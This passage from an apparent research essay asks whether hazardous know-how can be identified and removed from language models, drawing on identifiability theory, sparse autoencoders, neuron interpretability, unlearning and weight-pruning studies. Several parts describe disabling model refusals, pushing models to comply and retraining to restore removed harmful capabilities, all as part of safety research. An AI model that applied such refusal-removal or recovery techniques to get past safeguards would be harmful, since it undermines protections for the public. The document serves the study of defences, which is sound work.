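A theorem can rule out a rival function and still allow others that are almost identical to it. Manring and Huang use this to explain why their method fails on factors with a bounded range, where a network can closely imitate the rotated-Gaussian map. They note that piecewise-affine functions are similarly flexible, so the same problem limits Kivva and colleagues' result. They conclude that a practitioner has to know something substantive about the function that generated the data.

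In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) mixed two Gaussian factors with a piecewise-linear approximation of a twist like Ghosh and colleagues'. Kivva and colleagues' theorem covers this case, so the factors are identifiable up to a linear map. But a variational autoencoder initialized at the true solution moved away from it during training and learned a simple rotation of the data instead. The twisted data had almost the same distribution as untwisted data, so little counteracted the network's bias toward simple functions.

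Some assumptions need to hold only approximately. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and f is close to a local isometry (a function that preserves small distances), then the recovered factors contain only small errors. A developer would want this guarantee, but for text it would require a given step in hazard to change the text by about the same amount whatever else the text contained. That seems unlikely, because the same added detail might complete a nearly finished protocol but mean nothing in a beginner's essay.

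### A unique answer can be the wrong one

An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some solutions over others. It can select exactly one factorisation in which no factor matches what people call harmful. Suppose an analyst measures how far the use of each of four words departs from its average. Let g and h be independent Gaussian factors with variance 1. The table shows how much each word's use rises when a factor rises by one unit. The rival factors are again p = (g + h)/√2 and q = (g − h)/√2.

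| Word | g | h | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| culture | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| titre | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| virulence | 0 | 3 | 2.12 | −2.12 |

Both pairs of factors fit the data exactly. An analyst who prefers fewer dependencies chooses g and h, which have six, over p and q, which have eight. An analyst who prefers perpendicular influences chooses p and q, because the dot product of their columns is 0, compared with 4 for g and h. No other rotation does as well by either standard, so each analyst finds a unique answer and would find it again in a new sample. But if a developer takes p for the hazard and sets it to zero, a text with h = 2 and g = 0 changes to h = 1 and g = −1.

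Sparsity gives the right answer here only because the example includes a word that depends on hazard alone. If the words with a single cause instead depended on whether a text was a protocol or an essay, the sparsest factors would include one for protocols, and deleting it would remove harmless protocols too. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) accordingly treats interpretability as alignment between a model's representation and human concepts, which is different from whether the representation separates the factors that generated the data.

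A unique factorisation would still make labels more useful, because a few labelled texts might be enough to show which factor on a finite list tracks the hazard. Without one, labels have to distinguish the hazard from infinitely many possible mixtures. The matching factor could be the password in the pump example, but for the software flaws the best match would be the skill also needed to repair them.

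## What is determined inside a language model's activations

The identifiability theorems above concern the process that generates the texts, but a related theorem applies to a trained model's activations. If two language models assign the same probability to every next word after every text, then under a mild condition an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. This rules out the nonlinear mixing that unlabelled texts allow, but a linear map can still mix the hazard factor with the biology factor.

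### Why equal outputs give linearly related activations

A language model turns a text x into a list of d numbers, its final activations a(x). It also stores a list of d numbers t(y) for each token y, a word or piece of a word that could come next. The probability of y after x is proportional to exp(a(x)·t(y)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Comparing y with a fixed reference token y₀ cancels the constant of proportionality:

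log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = a(x)·[t(y) − t(y₀)].

Now take d tokens whose differences t(y) − t(y₀) are linearly independent, and make those differences the columns of a matrix L. The log-ratios for these tokens are then Lᵀa(x). A second model with the same outputs and the same d must have the same log-ratios, so Lᵀa(x) = L̃ᵀã(x), where the tildes mark the second model. Since L is invertible,

a(x) = Mã(x), with M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ.

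The matrix M is the same for every text, and it is invertible if the activations for different texts span all d dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) calls these requirements on tokens and texts the diversity condition and credits the result to Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021). A model with 4,000 dimensions needs at least 4,001 tokens and 4,000 texts, which is easy to satisfy.

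Marconato and colleagues also prove a version that drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. The linear relation covers only the part of the activations that affects the outputs. If the token differences all lie in a plane, for example, two models with equal outputs can differ in any way in the directions perpendicular to that plane. A hazard signal that existed only in those directions could not be detected from the outputs.

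Neither version covers earlier layers. One model could rearrange its activations nonlinearly at an early layer and undo the rearrangement later without changing its outputs.

### What a linear map preserves

If a direction w gives the hazard from one model's activations, so that w·a(x) = h for every text x, then the direction Mᵀw gives it from the other model's activations. Hazard is therefore linearly decodable either in all models with these outputs or in none of them. Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for the answers a model would give to a question. Suppose a linear function of a text's activations predicts how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" when asked after the text, and the function uses only the part of the activations that affects the outputs. Then a linear function also predicts the answer in every other model with the same outputs.

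Equivalent models also preserve intersections between subspaces. If the subspaces for hazard and biology share a line in one model, they share a line in every equivalent model, because an invertible map cannot merge two directions or split one.

Two models can give the same output probabilities even if the angles between directions in their activations differ. Suppose model C has activations (g, h) and model D has activations (g + h, h), where g measures a text's biology content and h measures its hazard. In model C, more biology moves the activations along (1, 0) and more hazard moves them along (0, 1), at right angles. In model D, the same changes move them along (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Model D's token vectors compensate, so that if the difference between two tokens' vectors is (1, 3) in model C, it is (1, 2) in model D. For a text with g = 2 and h = 1, the log-ratio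 of the two tokens' probabilities is then 2 + 3 = 5 in model C and 3 + 2 = 5 in model D.

The harm direction is therefore orthogonal to the benign one in model C but not in model D, even though the two models behave identically on every prompt. This difference matters because a common way to delete a concept is to erase the activations' component along a direction. The table shows what three edits do to the text with g = 2 and h = 1.

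| Edit | Result in model C | Result in model D |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the component along the direction in which hazard moves the activations | h = 0, g = 2 | h = −1, g = 2 |
| Erase the component along the direction that reads hazard | h = 0, g = 2 | h = 0, g = 3 |
| Subtract h times the direction in which hazard moves the activations | h = 0, g = 2 | h = 0, g = 2 |

In model D, the edit in the top row always leaves h = −g/2, so the edited hazard value depends on the biology. The edit in the middle row adds the original hazard value to the biology. Only the edit in the bottom row works in both models, because it uses one direction to measure the hazard and another to remove it.

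A developer also has to know the benign directions to find the direction that measures hazard. In model D, the directions (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) all give a reading of 1 for one unit of hazard, but only (0, 1) gives a reading of 0 for biology. This is the linear version of the earlier finding that a clean deletion requires identifying the benign block too.

A developer could also redefine what counts as a right angle. For any two directions that don't lie on the same line, some matrix Q makes them perpendicular under the inner product vᵀQv′. If Q is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix over some body of text, the angle is the same in every equivalent model. In the example, hazard and biology are then perpendicular exactly when g and h are uncorrelated in those texts. The angle therefore depends on the choice of texts, and adding a few thousand papers on harmless advanced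 biology would change it.

### Outputs that only nearly agree

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs. Marconato and colleagues point out that the outputs would be equal if both models reproduced the true distribution of text perfectly, but that a fixed number of dimensions may prevent this. The exponential formula also gives every sequence of tokens some probability, while some sequences have zero probability in real text.

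The proof uses logarithms of probabilities, which can differ greatly even when the probabilities are nearly equal. Two models can therefore make almost the same predictions and still be far from linearly related on some texts. Suppose that after some text, one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, and that they otherwise agree as closely as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is only about 0.000006. But the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9, as much as those of 50% and 0.05%, and the models' activations have to differ enough to produce this gap.

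Like that token, hazardous continuations are presumably so unlikely in most ordinary text that training hardly penalises a model for getting their probabilities wrong. If so, the theorem offers the least assurance about the part of the activations a developer wants to remove.

### Concepts as directions

Even if two models agreed exactly, that would not show that either has a direction for hazard. The existence of such directions is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a = Az, where a is the model's activations, z lists the concepts behind the text, and each column of the matrix A is one concept's direction.

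*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests two claims that usually accompany that hypothesis: that adding two concepts' directions represents both concepts together, and that a larger multiple of a direction represents more of the same concept. Hewitt trained steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A single vector steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on what multiple of it Hewitt added. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

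Hewitt found these vectors by optimising for them, so a defender of the hypothesis can call them unnatural. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural vector, and that vectors trained this way steer better than those from the usual methods. Hewitt acknowledges that many directions may still behave linearly. But the experiments give developers a reason to test a removal edit at the strength they will use, because subtracting twice as much of a "hazard direction" may not produce more of the same effect.

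### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, one way to look for them is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list of "latents", most of which are zero. Its decoder then reconstructs the original list by adding up one direction for each active latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active latents, in the hope that each latent will represent one concept.

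Enlarging an autoencoder's dictionary can make deleting a hazard latent less effective, even if the model and the texts stay the same. Suppose that among 100 texts, 80 contain only biology, 15 contain both biology and hazard, and 5 contain only hazard, always at strength 1. An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct everything only if one latent stands for biology and the other for hazard, so it activates 80 + 30 + 5 = 115 latents across the texts. With three latents, it can give the combination its own latent and activate only 100, so the sparsity penalty favours this solution. If a developer then deletes the latent labelled "hazard", only the 5 texts that contain hazard alone change. The 15 texts that contain both keep all of their hazard because they use the combined latent.

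Sparse coding has uniqueness theorems, but Joshi and colleagues explain that they require nearly uncorrelated directions, which related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness may not have. Without a guarantee of uniqueness, different training runs can produce different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. The encoder also has to estimate the active latents in a single step, and an analysis that Joshi and colleagues cite proves that such an encoder cannot find the best sparse solution even when the right directions are recoverable.

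Steering experiments give some support to these doubts. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders often do badly in causal tests, which change a latent and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The study instead factorised the activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into sparse combinations of neurons that fire together, and these features steered the models better than sparse autoencoder features did. A dictionary that mixes concepts would steer poorly, but poor steering could also have other causes.

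### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi and colleagues obtain a guarantee by changing the data. Their sparse shift autoencoder works on the difference between the activations of two texts. One pair describes a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame". Only three of the five concepts change. Those that stay the same cancel in the subtraction, so the method doesn't have to represent them. This helps because a model may have far more concepts than dimensions, which makes A impossible to invert as a whole.

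Let Δa be the difference in activations. The encoder E and decoder D are both linear, apart from constant terms, and training minimises

the average of ‖Δa − D(E(Δa))‖², subject to: the average number of nonzero entries in E(Δa) is at most β.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Concepts are linear in the activations, so Δa = AΔz.
2. The directions of the concepts that ever change within a pair are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than dimensions.
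3. The changes are varied enough to span all of these concepts.
4. For every concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must between them change each of the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

The first three assumptions determine the changes up to an invertible linear map, even without the limit on nonzero entries. Each learned direction could still change every concept, so this is not enough for editing. With the fourth assumption, and with β equal to the true average number of changed concepts, the method recovers each concept up to order and scale, because any remaining mixture would have more nonzero entries than β allows. Unlike the theorem on pairs by Locatello and colleagues, this one permits correlated concepts and a varying number of changes per pair, but it requires linearity.

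The first half of the fourth assumption, called support variability, fails when two concepts always change together. It can also fail when only one of them ever changes alone. Suppose some pairs change biology alone and others change both biology and hazard, but no pair changes hazard alone. An autoencoder can then meet the limit with a hazard entry that measures Δh exactly but whose decoder direction is the hazard direction minus, say, half the biology direction. Subtracting one unit of that direction from a text with g = 2 and h = 1 gives h = 0 and g = 2.5. The amount of biology mixed in is arbitrary, so the method detects hazard correctly but doesn't provide a reliable way to remove it. To fix this, the developer needs pairs with the same biology and different hazard.

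Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The table gives the average correlation between learned dimensions and known concepts, where 1 is perfect. The public sparse autoencoder is GemmaScope, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the concept labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
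| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful and untruthful answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The method did best on correlated concepts in simple word lists, as the theory predicts. There it also gave more accurate steering vectors, and a vector learned from English-to-French translations of words for occupations also worked on words for household objects. The probe scored higher on all four sets of real text. On refusal, the new method's lead over GemmaScope was smaller than its margin of ±0.04. The probe's score of 0.90 shows that information about refusal was linearly available, so the method missed some of it.

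The pairs in these tests came from benchmarks designed to contrast particular concepts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that practitioners could pair any two texts at random. This would be easy, but two random texts probably differ in thousands of ways, which would make the second assumption hard to meet. The number of changing concepts is also unknown in real text. When the researchers made the code longer than the number of changing concepts, the correlation score dropped substantially while steering became more accurate. They find this promising, but it also means that a good steering vector is not evidence of an identified concept.

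### Concept Component Analysis

Instead of assuming that concepts are linear, Liu and colleagues start from the process that generates text. Their result that activations approximately mix the concepts' log-probabilities can be written, for discrete concepts z₁, z₂ and so on, as

a(x) ≈ A[log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b.

The three conditions are that the tokens satisfy the diversity condition, that a text almost completely determines its concepts, and that changing the next token shifts the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

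Their method, Concept Component Analysis, tries to undo the mixing by A. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but applies the sparsity penalty to the concepts' probabilities instead of their log-probabilities. A concept with probability 0.99 has a log-probability of −0.01, while one with probability 0.001 has −6.9, so pushing log-probabilities towards zero would treat every concept as present. Liu and colleagues built 12 variants and report advantages over sparse autoencoders on models from three families and in a further test on 113 data sets.

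Liu and colleagues rely on sparse-coding theorems for a unique way to undo the mixing, but Joshi and colleagues doubt that theorems of this kind apply to language models. Liu and colleagues also warn that when there are more concepts than dimensions, several sparse solutions may fit equally well and some may capture noise.

Under the condition that a text determines its concepts, there is no component for anything the text doesn't reveal, such as a user's purpose. If the text does reveal a property, such as whether it contains hazardous know-how, the component is the probability that the text has that property. A model needs this component to recognise a dangerous protocol, but to write one it needs knowledge stored in its weights, and erasing the component wouldn't necessarily erase that knowledge.

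### Individual neurons

None of these theorems gives special status to the model's own coordinates, but some coordinates inside a layer are special. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, whose units each apply a nonlinear function to a single number. Rotating those numbers first would change the result, so these units have a special role in the computation that directions in the final activations don't have. The recent debate about "neurons" concerns these MLP units. The layers also read from and add to a running list of activations called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the MLP neurons, partly because this compression, called superposition, would cause too much interference if it happened everywhere.

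*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that most researchers, who for years thought neurons were too jumbled to study, misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the new estimate as a working hypothesis, and says the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as "one thing".

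A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

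A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Each neuron may be readable, but a developer would still have to work out which ones contribute to a hazard and what else those neurons do.

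In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is easy to describe and adds only one thing in any one text, but it corresponds to neither cybersecurity nor scripture. Deleting it would weaken both facts, though it might not erase either, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

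A readable unit is not necessarily an identified factor, because a short description can predict what a unit does even if other models that fit the data equally well contain no such unit. One network might have one neuron for biology and one for hazard, while a second has one for harmless biology and one for dangerous biology. All four neurons have short, accurate descriptions, but deleting the one for dangerous biology also removes the information that a hazardous text is about biology. Tigges and colleagues similarly say that whether a neuron counts as having a single meaning can depend on what one treats as a single concept.

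A neuron can be readable without being the smallest or most natural unit. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split neurons into finer directions by rotating their weights to maximise kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution. Linear ICA often uses the same measure to find the angle that separates non-Gaussian factors. The features in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* instead combine several neurons, and related features share some of them. All these units are interpretable, so we can't choose between them on readability alone.

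A more direct test would be to compare the neurons of several models trained on the same data from different seeds, similar to the test Manring and Huang ran on stock returns. A cruder test is to measure how well neurons detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap did this with neurons selected by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If any of those neurons had been the hazard factor itself, training on labelled examples should have given the classifiers little advantage.

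## How separable harm is in models trained in the usual way

A neuron that fires on harmful text may contribute little to a model's ability to write it. Ablation tests this more directly, by removing certain weights and measuring what the model can no longer do. The pruning study by Orgad and colleagues is the most striking success of this kind in models that weren't designed to make harmful capabilities separable.

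### How the method chooses weights

The method needs examples of harmful answers, which most released models refuse to write. Orgad and colleagues therefore disabled refusals in a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. For each request, the loss L is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer, so a higher loss means the model is less likely to give it. Each weight W then receives the score

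I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W,

averaged over the examples. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by approximately −I(W). A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, and zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.1. The weights with the most negative scores are the ones that do most to support harmful answers. Zeroing a weight with a positive score would make harmful answers more likely, which is why the sign matters.

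Many of these weights also matter for ordinary tasks. To protect them, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, because a large effect in either direction could be important. They then pruned the set difference

S(p, q) = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for harmless tasks).

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method selected the 0.004% of weights that best supported harmful answers (q) and protected 0.07% of weights (p). If the range of 0.0005–0.001% of weights set to zero holds for Llama, the method zeroed at most 80,000 of its eight billion weights, and at least three-quarters of the weights selected for harmful answers were also on the protected list. Harmful answers would then depend mostly on shared weights, which the method doesn't remove.

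### What pruning removed

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willingly and usefully it met the harmful request. A model that merely refused more often would also score low, so the hardest tests disabled refusals and pushed the model towards complying.

On the requests used to tune the method, the best settings that lowered trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points cut the harmfulness score by 82% for Llama, 95% for Qwen-14B and 91% for Qwen-32B. The method did less well on a separate set of requests, where pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35 and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

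These reductions depended on which weights the researchers removed. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Zeroing the next-ranked weights for harmful answers reduced harmfulness, but by less.

Pruning slightly reduced general abilities, instruction-following most of all. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for Qwen-14B. Pruning had a larger effect on responses to harmless questions about money. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards, while the Qwen models usually still answered but often apologised first.

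Pruning for one type of harm also reduced others. For example, removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues had excluded requests that belonged to both the pruning and testing categories. Writing malware and hate speech requires very different knowledge, so weights that both depend on are unlikely to hold the specialist knowledge for either. They more plausibly help the model continue a kind of answer it has learned to avoid.

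### How alignment training changes the separation

The developers of OLMo-3-7B released copies of the model from successive stages of training, which let the researchers see when the separation appeared. The table gives the largest cut in harmfulness the researchers could achieve while losing at most five percentage points of trivia accuracy. For both columns, they used an attack that pushes the model towards complying, and for the second they also disabled refusals. They ran the second test only on the last three stages.

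| Training stage | Cut with refusals in place | Cut with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 37% | – |
| Mid-training | 46% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 38% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, so much of the benefit disappeared once refusals were disabled. Training on preferred and rejected answers produced a separation that went beyond refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed little such separation, and pruning cut its harmful answers by only 12% when refusals were disabled. In the Qwen family, the researchers could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the 1.5-billion-weight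 model, but could do so increasingly well in larger models.

The OLMo stages differ in more than their safety content, and Orgad and colleagues say confirming the cause would take a more controlled experiment. But if alignment training is responsible, the boundary it creates probably follows what the model has learned to refuse. This would explain why pruning also affected harmless questions about money. A model presumably gains most of its knowledge of chemistry and computer security during initial training, when harmful answers were still hard to separate from everything else.

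### What the pruned models still knew

The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, though the average rating of their explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen-14B. They still recognised at least 90% of harmful requests, but Llama wrongly flagged 32% of harmless ones, up from 2%. The pruned models often refused even to discuss a harmful request, so the researchers had to get around refusals to measure these abilities.

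Explaining a danger takes less knowledge than creating it. Someone can know that a nerve agent is deadly without knowing how to make one. The recovery after retraining is therefore better evidence than such explanations that specialist knowledge survived, because the small set of harmful examples could hardly have supplied all the necessary facts. But the recovery was incomplete. Some answers had the format of real instructions but little usable content, perhaps because pruning had damaged some knowledge or because the retraining was too brief.

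Orgad and colleagues also tried to prune factual knowledge. They scored weights on the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions, again protected the weights important for harmless instructions, and pruned to varying degrees. When they had pruned for harmful answers, harmfulness fell steeply before trivia accuracy fell much. When they pruned for factual recall, trivia accuracy and harmfulness fell together, roughly in proportion, in all three models. The researchers conclude that separability depends on the ability targeted and that their method doesn't produce it for every target.

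This control is the part of the study closest to the problem of removing h, the hazardous know-how in the biology example. Its result is negative but not decisive. A useful harmful answer needs facts, so its score could fall even if the method had removed factual recall and nothing else. Trivia questions also cover a broad range of knowledge, and a narrow body of specialist facts might be easier to separate. Testing that would require pruning for one specialist field and measuring the effect on neighbouring fields.

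Orgad and colleagues also say that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. Keeping only those weights and setting all the others to zero destroys the model. Suppose the quality of a harmful answer is d × k, where d is the disposition to give it and k is the knowledge it needs. Setting d to zero removes the answer but leaves k unchanged, so anything that restores d also restores the answer. The evidence suggests the study isolated something much closer to d than to k.

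Even harmful dispositions don't all share one component. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investment tips, can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues reduced this spread by pruning a small set of weights before the training, though the models still learned the narrow bad advice. Pruning the weights for harmful answers did not reliably reduce the spread.

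### Where ordinary networks keep knowledge and skills

Skills can share neurons even when the tasks have nothing in common. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to work out whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits was odd or even. These puzzles came in two families that used entirely different positions. Each family had three simple puzzles and a composite of all three.

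The researchers then pruned the neurons that mattered least to one family's composite puzzle, removing as many as they could while still being able to restore that skill with brief retraining. In many networks, they could also restore part of the other family's composite skill, so pruning had not fully erased it. In other networks, the two skills were separate enough for pruning to erase the unwanted one. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Extra training with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero did separate the skills.

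The composite puzzles also show how a skill can depend on simpler ones. In a related experiment, 27 of 40 networks learned a composite of four simple puzzles when they also trained on the simple ones, but none of 40 learned it when they trained on the composite alone. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks solve the simple puzzles in one layer and combine the answers in the next. If so, the combining step resembles the joining trick in the tiger example, which a developer could remove without losing the benign pieces.

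Michaud and colleagues tried to reduce the language model Llama-3.2-1B to only the parts needed for Python code. After moderate retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those with the least estimated effect on Python. They found no sign of distinct "Python neurons", although they used a simple pruning method and did not test which other skills the model had lost.

Some knowledge seems to be stored in identifiable parts of a model's weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located vectors in the weights of two open models that encode particular concepts. Ablating these vectors removed the associated knowledge, while existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. The researchers built a test set from hundreds of such concepts, but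 because they selected concepts with identifiable vectors, their results don't show how much of a model's knowledge takes this form.

However, knowing where a model stores knowledge may not help a developer remove it. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained models with seven and eight billion weights on questions and answers about invented authors. They first taught each model the facts it should keep. They then taught it the facts it would later have to forget, changing only a random 10% of the MLP vectors thought to store facts. Finally, they applied unlearning either to those same vectors or to a different random 10%.

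Editing the right vectors gave no reliable advantage over editing the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues compared the two with four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and every difference had a p-value above 0.3. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so they could have missed a small advantage. But changing the wrong vectors could bring the outputs of the model's MLP blocks about as close to those of a model that had never learned the facts as changing the right ones could.

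Suppose, for example, that a model's recall of a fact is w₁ + w₂, and that learning the fact raises w₁ from 0 to 1 while w₂ stays at 0. Setting w₁ back to 0 erases the fact. Setting w₂ to −1 also brings recall to 0 but leaves the learned change in place, so any later training that moves w₂ back towards 0 will restore the fact.

Boglioni and colleagues, who confined invented people's details to known weights, tested for this kind of return. They scored each unlearning method on how well its changes distinguished the weights that stored the details from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in a one-billion-weight model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a reference method that was given the correct weights scored 0.915. The best existing method suppressed the addresses nearly as well as the reference method, but after retraining on other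 people's details, the model treated with the reference method leaked the fewest addresses.

These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who measured forgetting without this kind of retraining. Location may matter little for a model's output immediately after unlearning but more for what later training can recover. The evidence for the effect on recovery is mixed. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method resisted retraining as well as the reference method did. The reference method also used a different training objective, so its access to the correct weights may not explain the whole difference.

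In both experiments, the researchers chose where in the model the knowledge would go. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models in which training can change every weight. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in one place. Neither experiment varied entanglement, which Wybitul and colleagues treat as a separate question.

### The search for a safety subspace

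Safety might also occupy directions in a model's weights rather than individual weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. For each model, they found the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most. They did the same for versions trained only on safe responses.

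Ponkshe and colleagues then trained the models further on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. Removing the part of the new changes that lay along the directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. If the directions were specific to safety, this might have reduced only harmfulness. For about the same reduction in harmfulness, it also reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did. The researchers also trained on only harmful or only mathematical examples and kept just the part of the changes along the directions. In both cases, this part had more effect than the same amount of change along random directions, so the directions seem to be ones along which the model's behaviour changes easily, whatever it is learning.

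Two other comparisons also found no separate region for safety. Among the weight changes from harmful, safety and useful training, the harmful and safety changes were never the most similar pair. Harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping regions.

This is compatible with the pruning study. A few thousand scattered weights could strongly affect harmful answers while barely affecting the largest directions of change in a matrix with millions of entries. Orgad and colleagues also protected the weights that benign tasks needed, and most of their evidence for separation came from larger models.

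A subspace can be useful for defence without being specific to safety. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang et al. (2026) built a defence around a "safety-sensitive" subspace and tested it while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems. The average harmfulness score was 3.6% with their defence and 14.4% with an earlier one, while accuracy was 28% and 26% respectively. Protecting the subspace can therefore help preserve safety, but this comparison doesn't show that the subspace is specific to safety.

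### Why a successful ablation doesn't identify a factor

A successful ablation shows that a set of weights is needed for a behaviour under the conditions of the test. Identifying a factor also requires that any other set that works equally well represents the same factor. If the strength of a harmful answer is w₁w₂w₃k, where k is the knowledge it needs and the three weights all equal 1, setting any one of the weights to zero removes the answer. Three research groups could therefore each find a different "harm component" that passes the test, shares no weights with the other two and does not contain k.

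Failed ablations can also mislead. If a model stores a fact in two places and can use either, deleting one copy doesn't change the model's output, even though that copy contained the fact.

The pruning study includes a real case of different ablations with similar effects. Orgad and colleagues compared two ways of removing refusals, one of which deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. In Llama, the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%, yet removing either greatly reduced refusals. When the researchers also asked models to explain why requests were harmful, they found a difference that testing refusals alone would not have shown. After the larger deletion, Qwen-14B gave fluent but absurd reasons, such as that "pirate software" might refer to games about pirates. After the smaller one, models tended to carry out the request instead of explaining the harm.

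Different ablations can also interrupt different stages of the same process. *Mechanistic Unlearning*, a 2024 paper on locating and editing facts, distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract the answer. Breaking either stage could stop the model from giving its usual answer, but if the model still looks up the fact, an attacker might find another way to extract it. The paper therefore proposes that edits to the lookup stage should be more robust than edits to the extraction stage.

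Setting weights to zero may put a network into a state it never encountered in training, so a behaviour may disappear because of general disruption. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that problems with zero ablation have cast doubt on some older localisation studies. The random-pruning control shows that deleting that many weights isn't disruptive in itself. But when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals in their pruned models, harmful requests often produced repetitive or incoherent text, which looks more like a damaged process than the clean removal of one ability.

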